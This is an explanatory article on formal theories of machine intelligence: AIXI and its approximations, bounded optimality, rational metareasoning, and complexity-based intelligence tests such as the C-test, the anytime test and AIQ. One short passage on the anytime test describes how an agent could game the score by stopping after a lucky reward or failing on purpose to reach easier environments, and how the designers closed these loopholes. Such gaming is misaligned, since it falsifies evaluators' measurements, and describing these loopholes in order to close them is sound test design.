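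The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle is to determine whether a set of yes-or-no variables can satisfy every condition in a list, where each condition involves three variables, such as "A or B or not C". In the network, a fair coin sets each variable, further facts record which conditions hold, and a final fact records whether they all do. The final fact has a probability above zero exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a fast way to calculate that probability would also be a fast way to solve the puzzle. Whether puzzles like this can be solved quickly is the P versus NP question, which remains open.

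Planning can be harder than inference. If an agent always sees the complete state of a small world, it can find the best plan in a reasonable time. Partial observation makes this much harder, as in the standard test problem Tiger. A tiger is behind one of two doors and a pot of gold is behind the other. The agent loses 100 points for opening the tiger's door and earns 10 for finding the gold. It can also listen, which deducts 1 point and indicates the tiger's position correctly 85% of the time.

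After listening once, opening the safer-looking door has an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. If listening again gives the same result, the probability that the door is safe rises to about 97%, and the expected reward to about 6.7. The agent therefore has to base each action on what it has heard so far, and the number of possible plans grows very quickly with the number of steps. With three actions and two possible observations at each step, there are 2,187 plans for three steps and about 10⁴⁸⁸ for ten.

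Tiger is easy to solve, but Leike and Hutter cite proofs that the general problem is hard. Deciding whether any plan earns more than a given amount over a limited number of steps is *PSPACE-complete*. This means it is among the hardest problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory but possibly an unreasonable amount of time, and is at least as hard as anything in NP. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that, for some problems with no limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can answer the question in every case, even if the world has finitely many states and the agent knows exactly how it works.

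These results concern the worst case. Genewein and colleagues point out that approximate methods often work well in practice with far less computation than the worst case requires. An agent may therefore do well on most problems it meets, even though no program can solve them all efficiently.

### MC-AIXI-CTW

In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009; journal version 2011), Veness, Ng and colleagues described what they called the first computationally feasible approximation to AIXI. Their agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, replaces each of AIXI's two impossible calculations with a manageable one.

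For learning, it uses *context tree weighting*. The agent considers only rules that predict the next bit of its experience from the most recent bits, rather than every program. One rule might be "after a 1, expect another 1 with probability 0.9; after 00, expect a 1 with probability 0.2". The agent combines all such rules up to a fixed memory length and gives simpler ones more weight, as AIXI does with programs. By reusing calculations that the rules share, it computes this combination exactly, and the time per step doesn't increase as it gains experience.

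The agent plans using *Monte Carlo tree search*. It uses its learned rules to simulate a sample of possible futures, whereas AIXI examines all of them. It runs more simulations of actions that have turned out well so far, then compares the actions' average rewards.

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on nine small problems without telling it the rules. On eight of them it came close to the best possible performance, given enough experience and search. These are the requirements for five of the eight:

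| Problem | Steps of experience | Simulations per action | Seconds per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 |
| Noughts and crosses | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 |
| Kuhn poker (three cards) | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 |

The agent matched or beat two other learning algorithms. Veness and colleagues also replaced its tree search with a simpler planner that did not build a tree. This made little or no difference on most problems, which they attributed to their modest choice of problems. On the one exception, Extended Tiger, the average reward per step fell from 3.97 to −0.97. In that problem, the agent must listen while sitting and then stand up before it can open a door.

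The ninth problem was a version of Pacman with about 10⁶⁰ possible states, in which the agent could see only its immediate surroundings. The agent learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill. It also sometimes behaved erratically in long empty corridors.

In 2012 Hutter called this work a practical breakthrough that had finally muted the criticism that his approach was only a theory. The results show that AIXI's design can inspire a working program, but they are weak evidence that the program is nearly as general as AIXI. Veness and colleagues chose the program's memory length and planning horizon separately for each problem. The program also had to try random actions at first, because calculating when exploration is worthwhile took too much computation. Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect the program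 to cope with real images or sound.

Its limited memory also excludes some very simple environments. For example, a button might give a reward only at steps 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 and so on. A short program can produce this pattern, so Legg and Hutter's measure gives the environment a high weight. But the gaps between rewards keep growing and eventually exceed any fixed memory length. From then on, the agent cannot predict the next reward.

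### Recent versions and today's AI systems

AIXI considers only computable environments, but it is itself incomputable. It therefore has no accurate model of a world that contains another AIXI agent, or of itself as part of the world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* addresses this with an agent that predicts its own actions as well as its observations. In a prisoner's dilemma against an identical copy, an agent that reasons as AIXI usually does treats the copy's choice as fixed and defects. The embedded agent treats its own choice as evidence of what the copy will do, so it can cooperate.

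The construction relies on a *reflective oracle*, a hypothetical device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle. It avoids contradictions by answering some questions at random. No computer can implement the oracle exactly, so the construction solves the problem of self-reference but does not make the agent computable.

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) brings the theory closer in form to practical reinforcement learning. Most practical methods are *model-free*, which means they learn which actions lead to high reward without predicting everything the environment will do. The paper's agent, AIQI, predicts the total reward that will follow each available action over a fixed number of steps. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but occasionally takes a random one to keep exploring. With suitable settings,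 its expected future reward eventually stays within any chosen margin of the best possible.

AIXI has no such guarantee for small margins, because no agent without randomness can have one. But Kim and Lee's proof assumes that the agent's hypotheses include a correct description of the rewards it will earn. Those rewards depend on the agent's own behaviour, which depends on its hypotheses. Kim and Lee also use a reflective oracle to show that the assumption can be met for a broad class of environments. They have tested a computable approximation, but the guarantee covers only the ideal agent.

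*The World Is Bigger!* (2025) calls practical approximations of AIXI a key area of interest and still cites the work of Veness and colleagues as its example. Genewein and colleagues instead see a possible link to today's AI systems. Training a large model to predict internet text makes it good at compressing that text, which they suggest is a limited version of Solomonoff's prediction method. Adding search and planning would then give a system with the same two parts as AIXI.

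They regard it as an open question how far current AI agents fit this description, and acknowledge that the theory of AIXI has not been the main driver of modern AI. AIXI is a learning procedure that starts with no experience, so a trained language model should be compared with an AIXI that has seen the same training data. The resemblance is a reason to expect that better prediction and planning will make systems more general. But researchers cannot determine how close any existing system's score is to AIXI's, because they can calculate neither score.

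## Bounded optimality, or the best program for a finite machine

Russell wanted a definition of intelligence that was certain to have a solution. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that AIXI maximises expected reward without accounting for its own computation. Perfect rationality also ignores computation. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian instead proposed finding the best program that a particular machine can run.

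### Four candidate definitions

Russell and Subramanian compared four properties that AI researchers might aim for. To see how they differ, suppose a machine has to pick one of several options. A correct choice scores 10 points minus the number of seconds it took, and a wrong choice scores zero. The machine can run any one of three programs.

| Program | Time | Correct | Score | Score on a machine eight times faster |
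|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 1 second | 60% | 0.60 × 9 = 5.4 | 5.9 |
| Medium | 3 seconds | 85% | 0.85 × 7 = 5.95 | 8.2 |
| Exact | 8 seconds | 100% | 1.00 × 2 = 2 | 9 |

*Perfect rationality* would mean making the correct choice immediately and scoring 10, which none of the programs can do. Russell and Subramanian reject perfect rationality as a goal because computing which action to choose takes time. Behaviour is *feasible* on a given machine only if some program can produce it there in time, so even computable behaviour may not be feasible. In tournament chess, a program that searched to the end of the game would lose on time before it found the best move.

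*Calculative rationality* is the ability to eventually work out the perfect decision. The exact program has this property but scores lowest of the three. A calculatively rational chess program may take 10⁵⁰ times too long to move. Russell and Subramanian think AI researchers mostly designed such programs and then tried to speed them up, with little theory to guide them.

*Metalevel rationality* means choosing the best computation for each decision. Suppose the medium program solves every problem that the quick one does. An ideal chooser would run the quick program on the 60% of problems it can solve, the medium program on the next 25% and the exact program on the remaining 15%, scoring 0.60 × 9 + 0.25 × 7 + 0.15 × 2 = 7.45. But working out which program to use also takes time, and each second lowers the score by 1. If choosing takes more than 1.5 seconds, the machine would score higher by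 always running the medium program. Russell and Subramanian object that this choice is often harder than the original problem.

*Bounded optimality* means running the program that does best overall on the given machine. The medium program does best on this machine, with a score of 5.95. On a machine eight times faster, the exact program does best, with a score of 9.

### Satisficing and the cost of deliberation

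According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, in the 1950s Herbert Simon wanted to replace perfect rationality with behaviour that fits the information and computing power people and animals have. His best-known proposal was *satisficing*, which means taking the first option found that meets a preset standard, called the aspiration level.

Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, gives the example of a woman who needs a hotel room for a conference. It must cost less than $150, be within five miles, have at least three stars and include breakfast. She looks at rooms one at a time and books the first that qualifies. This saves effort, but she may reject an excellent $100 room six miles away and end up in a barely adequate one at the top of her price range.

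Russell and Subramanian accept that satisficing describes some real behaviour, but say it never became a general guide to designing agents. Researchers could calculate the best aspiration level for certain problems while leaving the rest of the agent's design fixed.

The statistician I. J. Good came closer to bounded optimality. Doyle explains in *Bounded Rationality* (1998) that Good called the usual ideal "Type 1" rationality and contrasted it with "Type 2", which takes into account the resources that deliberation uses. Russell and Subramanian interpret Type 2 as metalevel rationality, because Good seemed to be looking for the right amount of thought to give each decision, but they allow that he may have meant agent design in general.

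### Deciding how to decide

Accounting for the time and effort that deliberation takes seems to lead to an endless regress. In Thorstad's example, someone deciding how much to save for retirement could first choose a method, such as a rule of thumb or a detailed forecast. But choosing a method takes thought too, so she could first decide how to choose one, and so on. Some theorists have tried to prove that this series of problems converges on a final one with a best solution. Thorstad objects that each added level makes the problem less like one a person with limited time faces.

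Bounded optimality avoids the regress by comparing whole programs. If a program reasons about how to reason, the time this takes counts against its score like any other computation. *Computational Rationality* (Lewis, Howes and Singh, 2014) therefore distinguishes the work of running the best program, which falls to the agent, from the work of finding it, which may fall to an engineer or to a long process of learning or evolution. An engineer can still face the regress when deciding how long to keep looking for a better program.

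The best program can still make bad choices. In the invented case, the medium program is wrong 15% of the time. Russell concludes that it makes no sense to call an action rational for a machine with limited computing power, and that we can only ask which program does best on average.

Thorstad argues against judging actions only by the procedure that produced them. One of his examples is a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, though the tempting answer is 10. Trusting quick answers may be a good policy, since checking all of them would take too much effort, but 10 cents is still wrong. Thorstad wants a theory that can assess the policy and the answer separately, but bounded optimality assesses only the policy.

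### Why a best program always exists

Let M be the machine and E a class of environments, each with a probability. The value V(l, M, E) of a program l is the expected utility, under a utility function U, of what happens when l runs on M in those environments. The bounded-optimal program is then

l_opt = arg max V(l, M, E), over all programs l that M can run

Perfect rationality has the same formula, except that the maximum is over every possible rule from histories to actions, including rules that no program can follow in time.

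A machine with finite memory can hold only finitely many programs, so at least one of them must have the highest expected utility. Russell and Subramanian consider a chess computer with 8 megabytes of memory, or 2²⁶ bits. It can hold 2 to the power of 2²⁶ different programs, a number with more than 20 million digits. Most do not play legal chess, but at least one has the best expected results under tournament conditions.

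An ideal agent always does better by pressing Wyeth and Hutter's button later, so it has no best time to press, but a finite machine still has a best program. A deterministic machine with n bits of memory can be in only 2ⁿ states, so if nothing around it changes, it must press within 2ⁿ steps or it never will. The best program therefore counts for as long as the machine's memory allows and then presses.

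We can know that a best program exists without knowing which one it is. If there are finitely many environments, all of them computable, and every task has a time limit, a finite procedure can find the best program by trying every program in every environment. Bounded optimality is therefore calculable in such cases, but this procedure would be hopelessly slow even for the small chess computer.

### Sorting letters

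Russell and Subramanian could find the best program for much simpler agents. Their main example is an agent that reads the zip codes on letters and sorts the letters into bins. It has a set of procedures, such as neural networks of different sizes, each with a known running time and a known average quality. It runs some of them in a fixed order, and when time is up it acts on the result of the best one it has completed.

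If the deadline is known, the best program is the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. If each second carries a fixed penalty, the best program is the procedure with the highest quality after subtracting the total penalty for the time it takes. Running several procedures becomes useful when the deadline is uncertain because the next letter might arrive at any moment.

Suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time in the next 10 seconds. Three procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The slowest finishes in time only 30% of the time, so running it alone has a value of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Running the 2-second procedure and then the 5-second one yields 0.2 if the deadline falls between 2 and 7 seconds, and 0.5 if it falls later:

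0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25

No program does better, though running the 5-second procedure alone does equally well.

With n procedures, there are 2ⁿ sequences worth considering. Russell and Subramanian prove that an algorithm can find the best one in time proportional to n² × L, where L is the total running time of all the procedures. For some kinds of deadline, time proportional to n² or n³ is enough.

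Another theorem covers procedures that the designer has to learn from experience. Suppose each learned procedure is within 0.02 of the best possible one with the same running time, and each estimate of quality is within 0.01 of the truth. The resulting program then falls short of the best by at most 0.02 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.04. The learning methods guarantee this accuracy only with high probability, so the bound also holds only with high probability.

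The engineers of a real mail sorter had used a single network. Russell and Subramanian simulated a sorter that could choose among 40 networks, assuming that a network running for time t is correct with probability 1 − e^(−0.9t). At about six letters a minute, the best sequence of networks did about 7% better than the best single network, with no extra computing power. Starting with a quick network let the machine reject fewer letters when the next one arrived early. The advantage grew as arrivals became more irregular.

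The gain depends on an assumed accuracy curve. The proof also covers only fixed sequences of the available networks, so a different kind of program might do better on the same machine. But Russell and Subramanian met their goal of proving that a particular design is the best in a clearly defined class.

### A looser standard

A slightly faster machine can change which program is best. To get more general results, Russell and Subramanian define a program l as *asymptotically bounded optimal* if there are constants k and n₀ such that, for every rival program l′ and every level of complexity n above n₀,

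V*(l, kM, n, E) ≥ V*(l′, M, n, E)

Here kM is the machine M made k times faster or given k times the memory, and V* is a program's lowest value across all environments of complexity n. When n is large enough, the program's lowest value on kM is at least as high as that of any other program on M. This extends the usual standard for algorithms, which also ignores constant factors in running time.

A second version compares average values instead of lowest ones, and the invented case shows how lenient it can be. On a machine twice as fast, the exact program scores 6, which beats the best score of 5.95 on the original machine. But the quick program also passes, because it reaches 5.95 on a machine 12 times faster. Russell and Subramanian say they would be satisfied with such a program "unless *k* were enormous", which doesn't specify how large *k* can be.

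The looser standard allows one program to handle many kinds of deadline. The program runs the best procedure for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, 4 seconds, 8 seconds and so on. On a machine four times faster, its result is always at least as good as that of a program designed for the actual deadline. The machine must be four times faster because the last time limit may be up to twice as long as necessary and, since the limits double, all the attempts together take less than twice as long as the last one.

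With the three procedures above, this universal program produces the 0.2 result after 0.5 seconds and the 0.7 result after 2.75 seconds. On the original machine, the best sequence needs 2 seconds for the 0.2 result and 7 seconds for the 0.5 result. The universal program also needs a stopping rule. It can stop when it receives a signal that time is up, or when its result reaches a preset quality, which is much like Simon's aspiration level.

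### Finding the program, and choosing the terms

Finding the best program can be harder than the problem the program has to solve. John Binder showed that even for the simple agents above, choosing the best sequence can take exponentially many steps in the worst case, if an algorithm can learn about the deadline only by querying its probability one moment at a time. The best sequence for the simulated sorter is much easier to find, because its 40 running times add up to only 820. This makes n² × L about 1.3 million, whereas there are about a trillion sequences. Russell and Subramanian expected exact bounded optimality to be difficult for richer sets of programs, and thought that most of the designs would have to come from learning.

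The answer also depends on M, E and U. In the invented case, a faster machine makes the exact program best. If the environments contained easier problems and the quick program got 70% of them right, it would score 6.3, which could be higher than the medium program's score. If each second took 0.1 off the score instead of 1, the exact program would score highest, with 9.2. The definition doesn't determine any of these inputs, so someone has to choose them.

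Bounded optimality is relative to the machine, so a thermostat that runs the best program for its tiny chip is bounded optimal, while a powerful computer with a slightly flawed program is not. Bounded optimality therefore cannot serve as a scale of intelligence as Legg and Hutter's measure does. Russell and Subramanian partly avoid this problem by describing AI as the study of bounded optimality in complex environments and on reasonably powerful machines. This excludes the thermostat, but only by adding a separate judgement about which tasks and machines are interesting.

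The definition's dependence on the machine is also an advantage, because a machine's limits can change which behaviour is best. In a prisoner's dilemma with a fixed number of rounds, unlimited reasoners defect throughout. Abraham Neyman proved that if the players' memories are small enough relative to the number of rounds, they can reach an equilibrium in which they mostly cooperate. A designer who tried to approximate the unlimited ideal would miss this equilibrium.

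### Human minds as bounded machines

Lewis and colleagues use bounded optimality to study the limits of the human mind. They propose a model of the mind's machinery, calculate the best program for it, and compare that program's behaviour with people's.

In one set of experiments, participants responded aloud to a tone and pressed a button in response to a visual pattern. They earned points for speed and lost points for responding in the wrong order. Lewis and colleagues compared a model that can select only one response at a time with one that can select both at once. Across four experiments, the predictions accounted for between 77% and 89% of the variation in the time of the second response, and the one-at-a-time model fitted better. However, the best programs for both models slowed down when doing two tasks, so this slowing is not evidence of a one-at-a-time limit, although many psychologists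 had thought it was.

In another experiment, participants decided whether six four-letter strings were all words. They looked at each string for longer when the payments favoured accuracy over speed, as the model predicted. A model that included the delays in moving the eyes matched their behaviour better than one without them.

The danger of this method is that researchers can make almost any behaviour optimal by choosing a suitable machine, environment and utility function. Russell acknowledges that, with enough assumptions, people's so-called mistakes result from a well-designed program. In a test devised by the psychologist Peter Wason, people see cards showing A, K, 7 and 2 and have to check the rule that a card with an A on one side has a 7 on the other. The correct choice is to turn over the A and the 2, but many people choose the A and the 7. The psychologists Mike Oaksford and Nick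 Chater argued that this is a sensible way to gather information in a world where the properties people reason about are usually rare. Whether the choice is a mistake therefore depends on the utility function.

Lewis and colleagues reduce this danger by using the payments in the experiment as the utility function and selecting programs for their utility, never for their fit to the data. But they did fit one setting in the eye-movement model, the amount of perceptual noise, to people's behaviour. They also accept that a different machine or environment might have explained the results equally well.

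### Choosing what to compute

Metalevel rationality is still used as a practical technique called *rational metareasoning*. A program estimates the value of a possible computation, which *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) defines as the expected improvement in the decision minus a penalty for deliberation. In the invented case, suppose the quick program has produced an answer and the machine could now run the medium one as well. This would raise the chance of being correct from 60% to 85% but bring the total time to 4 seconds. The expected score would then fall from 5.4 to 0.85 × 6 = 5.1, so the machine should stop.

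Russell used this technique to control the search in game-playing programs. A chess player doesn't spend time planning how to exploit a foolish reply that the opponent is unlikely to make. The estimates are approximate, so the resulting program may be good without being bounded optimal.

AI models that write out their reasoning before answering face a similar decision about when to stop. *Critical Thinking* (2025) found that accuracy peaked at a length of reasoning that depended on the model and the task. This does not show that extra reasoning caused the errors, because a model may write more when it has already gone wrong. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) proposes a better test, in which the same model gets the same problem with randomly assigned limits on its reasoning.

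*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) recommends Simon's bounded rationality as a foundation for AI agents, because these agents must decide how much computation, money and human attention to use for each choice. In *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026), an agent that explicitly decided which work to do next outperformed its counterparts in every matched comparison at the main budgets, across four benchmarks and three leading models. It also used more of its budget, so better choices may not explain the whole improvement.

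*Are More Tokens Rational?* (Hu, Roshan and Varma, 2026) tested whether language models adapt their methods to a problem without any reward for saving computation. The models had to find which two of up to 16 variables determined an outcome. They could check each pair against all the evidence, or go through the evidence and eliminate pairs that did not fit. Models from DeepSeek and Qwen mostly checked pairs when there were few variables and switched to elimination as the number grew. The switch was weaker or absent when the logical rule meant that each piece of evidence eliminated fewer pairs.

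Hu and colleagues call this compelling evidence that the models make rational use of limited resources. It shows that the models adapt sensibly, but Hu and colleagues did not measure the resources each method used or calculate which program would have been best. The models may also have learned when to switch methods by training on examples of human reasoning.

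## Intelligence tests derived from the formal definition

Bounded optimality compares programs that run on the same machine, so it gives no common scale for people, animals and computers. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence measure does give one, but nobody can calculate it. Since the 1990s, a few researchers have used the same mathematics to design tests that finish in a reasonable time.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, set out the changes needed to turn the definition into a test. A test can average the agent's scores over a random sample of environments instead of covering infinitely many. It can also stop each interaction after a fixed time or number of steps. The weights are harder to handle because they need a computable substitute for Kolmogorov complexity.

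### Levin's Kt

A popular substitute is *Kt*, which the computer scientist Leonid Levin introduced in the 1970s. It combines the length of a program with its running time:

Kt(x) = the smallest value of ℓ(p) + log₂ t(p), over all programs p that produce x

Here ℓ(p) is the length of the program in bits and t(p) is the number of steps it takes. Because of the logarithm, doubling the running time raises the total by 1, the same as adding one bit of length. A 20-bit program that takes 1,024 steps has a total of 20 + 10 = 30. A 25-bit program that produces the same string in 8 steps has a total of 25 + 3 = 28, so it is better.

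Counting time makes the quantity computable. Once a search has found a program with a total of 28, a 15-bit program can have a lower total only if it finishes in fewer than 2¹³ steps. The search can abandon that program after 2¹³ steps, without knowing whether it would ever have halted. Kolmogorov complexity has no such cutoff, because a shorter program counts no matter how long it runs.

Kt is also a natural measure of difficulty. Levin described a search that runs all programs side by side and gives shorter ones more time. It finds a program p within about 2^ℓ(p) × t(p) steps, a number whose base-2 logarithm is ℓ(p) + log₂ t(p). Each extra point of Kt therefore doubles the time this search may need to find the pattern behind a string.

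### The C-test

The first test based on Kt is older than Legg and Hutter's measure. José Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado introduced the C-test in 1998, and Hernández-Orallo was still developing it in 2000. Test-takers continue sequences of letters, as in many IQ tests. In ordinary testing, a question is hard if many earlier test-takers got it wrong. In the C-test, the difficulty of a question is the Kt of its sequence on a very simple computer, so it does not depend on who has taken the test before. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe reproduce three of the questions:

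| Difficulty | Sequence | Next letter |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | a, d, g, j, … | m |
| 12 | a, a, z, c, y, e, x, … | g |
| 14 | c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d, … | d |

The second sequence alternates between two simpler ones. The first, third, fifth and seventh letters are a, z, y and x, which run backwards through the alphabet, wrapping from a to z. The second, fourth and sixth are a, c and e, which skip a letter each time. The next letter belongs to this second series, so it is g.

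A sequence can always continue in more than one way, so the designers kept only sequences with one clearly simplest explanation. For example, they would reject the sequence a, b, b, c, c. If the rule is to write the first letter once, the second twice and the third three times, the next letter is c. If the rule is to write a once and every later letter twice, the next letter is d. The two rules are about equally simple, so neither answer is clearly right.

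When people took the test, they solved fewer sequences as the difficulty rose from 7 to 14. Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests*, calls these results preliminary and reports that people who did well also tended to do well on an ordinary IQ test. The fall in scores is good evidence that Kt captures some of what makes a pattern hard for people to find, because the difficulty levels were calculated, not set from human results. The link with IQ is less surprising, since many IQ tests also contain letter sequences.

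The calculation takes an enormous amount of computation for longer programs. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) reports that finding the complexity of a single 15-symbol program for the C-test meant running more than two trillion programs. Legg and Veness also consider the C-test incomplete as a test of intelligence, because the test-taker only makes predictions and never has to explore an unfamiliar situation or give up a reward now for a larger one later.

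### A 960-line program with an average IQ

Sanghi and Dowe (2003) gave a stronger warning about tests of this type in *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests*. They described a program of about 960 lines that took 12 published IQ tests. It looked for keywords such as "next" and "sequence" to identify the type of question, then applied a rule for that type. For a number sequence, it checked a few common patterns, such as adding or multiplying by the same number each time.

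The program scored above 100 on eight of the tests, with a highest score of 112.5. It did badly on tests that relied on language and general knowledge, with a lowest score of 59. Its average was 96, close to the human average of about 100.

Sanghi and Dowe gave the program considerable help by rewriting most of the questions in a format it could read. It could not process pictures, so they gave it the score that guessing would earn on average, such as a quarter of a point for a question with four options. It had no method for six of the nine kinds of question they had identified. These limitations make the result more damaging for the tests, because a program with so few abilities still came close to the human average. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012) explain in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* that the program worked because most IQ questions belong to a small number of types.

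Hernández-Orallo and Dowe concluded that the C-test had important limitations and could not be universal. The program never took the C-test, so their conclusion is an inference from similar questions. The inference is reasonable, because anyone who knows that a test consists of letter sequences can write a program that solves only those.

Such a specialised program would, like Deep Blue, have a very low universal intelligence, so the result does not count against Legg and Hutter's definition. But any practical test covers only a few environments, and a programmer may be able to prepare for those.

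### The anytime test

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wanted a test that would suit any agent, from an insect to a superintelligence, and that an examiner could stop at any moment. The result would be more accurate the longer the test ran.

A random sample of environments drawn with Legg and Hutter's weights would not work well as a test. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe estimate that about 16 of the simplest environments would take up around 95% of the weight. Many simple environments also give the same reward whatever the agent does, so they cannot distinguish between agents. Adding complex environments does not necessarily help, because an agent may never encounter the complexity. For example, if an environment becomes interesting only after one particular series of 20 choices between left and right, an agent choosing at random would find that series about once in a million attempts.

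They therefore restricted the environments in two ways. At every point, the agent must still be able to change its rewards within a set number of steps. This excludes Hutter's example of heaven and hell, where one early choice fixes all later rewards. Rewards must also range from −1 to 1, and a random agent must average 0. Otherwise, an agent could build up a high score just by acting many times. They measured complexity with an adapted version of Kt, which adds an environment's program length to the logarithm of its slowest response time.

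The test then works like this:

1. It starts at a complexity level of 1 and with a time slot of one microsecond.
2. It picks an environment of about the current level that the agent has not seen before, and the agent interacts with it until the time slot ends.
3. If the agent's average reward there was r, the level is multiplied by 1 + r/2.
4. The time slot becomes 50% longer, and the test returns to step 2.

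The agent's score at any moment is its average reward over all environments so far. An agent at level 10 that averages 0.6 moves up to level 13. If it then averages −0.4, it drops to level 10.4.

The first few dozen time slots are too short for a person to do anything, but together they last only about three seconds. The slot length exceeds one second after 35 increases and two minutes after 46. Fast agents start to score earlier, so speed matters more in a short test than in a long one.

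Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also closed some loopholes. An agent that earns a good reward with its first random action might then stop acting to protect its average. The test therefore ignores some of an agent's latest rewards if it stops acting before the end of a time slot. For example, if an agent takes ten actions in the first two seconds of a ten-second slot and then waits, only its first two rewards count.

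Another trick would be to fail on purpose to return to easier environments. If any negative reward lowered the level by a full step, an agent could alternate between earning almost 1 and losing 0.01, and average about 0.5 without ever facing a hard problem. Under the actual rule, a reward of 1 raises the level by 50%, and a reward of about −0.67 is needed to bring it back down, so the agent would average only about 0.17.

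Hernández-Orallo and Dowe had designed the test but not yet tried it in an experiment. They gave only illustrative results for different kinds of agents, and did not know how long it would take to assess a person or an ape reliably.

### People against Q-learning

The anYnt research project worked on building such a test between 2009 and 2011. As part of it, Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues compared people with Q-learning, according to the project's *Anytime Universal Intelligence*. Q-learning, one of the most basic reinforcement learning algorithms, keeps a table of estimates of the future reward for each action in each situation, and adjusts them after every step.

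Legg and Veness describe the environments as tiny worlds with three, six or nine states and random connections between them. The sources of reward and punishment moved along a fixed random path. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues estimated each world's complexity by compressing a description of it with gzip, an ordinary file-compression program. People did no better than Q-learning.

Almost everyone would say that a person is more intelligent than a table of numbers, so this test was flawed as a general measure of intelligence. Legg and Veness suspect that the environments caused the problem, because algorithms handle simple random patterns well compared with humans. People could not use language, their knowledge of physical objects or their understanding of other people in a world with nine states and random connections.

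The result's implications for the definition are less clear. The experiment covered a very narrow class of environments, which did not come from a universal computer, so it did not estimate anyone's universal intelligence. But Legg and Hutter's formula also gives most of its weight to simple, abstract environments, and they had themselves suggested that people might not score much higher than some machine learning algorithms. A better test that confirmed this would give reason to doubt that the definition matches what people mean by intelligence.

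### Algorithmic IQ

Legg and Veness stayed closer to the original formula. Their Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ, avoids calculating complexity at all. They generate random programs and use each one as an environment. Short programs come up more often, so the right weights appear automatically. The score is then a plain average:

AIQ = (1/N) × (total of the agent's rewards in N randomly chosen programs)

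This differs slightly from weighting each environment by its shortest program, because every program that produces an environment adds to its chance of selection, though the shortest adds the most.

The programs are in BF, a minimal language with eight symbols. Four move along a tape of numbers and raise or lower the current number, two read and write, and two mark the beginning and end of a loop. Legg and Veness added a ninth symbol that writes a random number. At each step, the program receives the agent's actions and writes out a reward followed by an observation. For example, the program ",.." reads an action and writes it out twice, first as the reward and then as the observation, so the agent only has to discover which action gives the highest reward.

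Because some programs run forever, Legg and Veness discarded any program that took more than 1,000 computing steps to respond, which removed about 10% of them. They also ran each program twice, once with its rewards as written and once with the signs reversed, so an agent that acts at random has an AIQ of zero.

They compared six agents, using 10,000 sampled programs for all but the last, which needed too much computation. With 100,000 steps in each environment, the agents finished in this order, from lowest to highest:

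| Agent | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| Random | Picks every action at random |
| Freq | Usually takes the action with the best average reward so far, ignoring observations |
| Q(0) | Uses basic Q-learning |
| Q(λ) | Also gives credit for a reward to earlier actions |
| HLQ(λ) | Does the same, and adjusts its own learning rate |
| MC-AIXI | Uses the approximation of AIXI by Veness and colleagues |

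Legg and Veness had expected this order. With fewer steps, all the learning agents scored lower, and MC-AIXI lost its lead because its complex model of the world takes longer to learn. Giving MC-AIXI more simulations for planning consistently raised its score. A longer memory seemed to stop helping beyond a length of eight, though the estimates were too imprecise to be sure. The order of the agents stayed much the same when Legg and Veness changed the number of symbols on the tape or had programs write the observation before the reward.

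These results show that it is possible to estimate a version of universal intelligence, and that it ranks simple learning algorithms sensibly. Legg and Veness acknowledge that no experiment can prove a test of intelligence correct, and that they tried only one programming language with minor variations. They also tested only reinforcement learning algorithms and simpler agents, not people, so the experiment could not reveal the problem that Insa-Cabrera and colleagues had found.

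The sampled environments were not especially lifelike either. Almost 40% of the programs had ten symbols or fewer. Legg and Veness found that programs with fewer than five symbols produced nothing very interesting, while many with 30 seemed incomprehensible to them.

Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, proposed sampling games instead, because people already find them meaningful. They would describe the games in a special language and choose simpler and faster ones more often, using a formula like Levin's. Each agent would have a fixed amount of time per game and could practise before deciding when its results should start to count, so it would lose nothing by exploring at first. This proposal gives up some generality, since whoever designs the language decides which games are simple.

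### Testing large language models

No one appears to have published an estimate of universal intelligence for a large language model, probably in part because it would take so much computation. Repeating the AIQ experiment with 10,000 programs and 100,000 steps in each would require a billion actions, and a language model would have to process a new observation before each one. Shorter runs would take less computation, but the 2011 results suggest that they can change the ranking.

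Some research on language models refers to the definition without using the formula. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024), for example, cites Legg and Hutter's working definition but measures intelligence as a model's average score on benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics. This average depends on which benchmarks the researchers chose.

Tests based on algorithmic complexity come closer. *SuperARC* (Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, 2026) tests leading models on prediction and compression, using problems of increasing complexity. In *Artificiality's First Exam*, Hernández-Orallo (2026) reports its main finding: when asked for the rule behind a sequence, the models mostly gave the equivalent of "print the sequence". He objects that most of the sequences consist of 0s and 1s, and that the test does not exclude sequences with several reasonable continuations.

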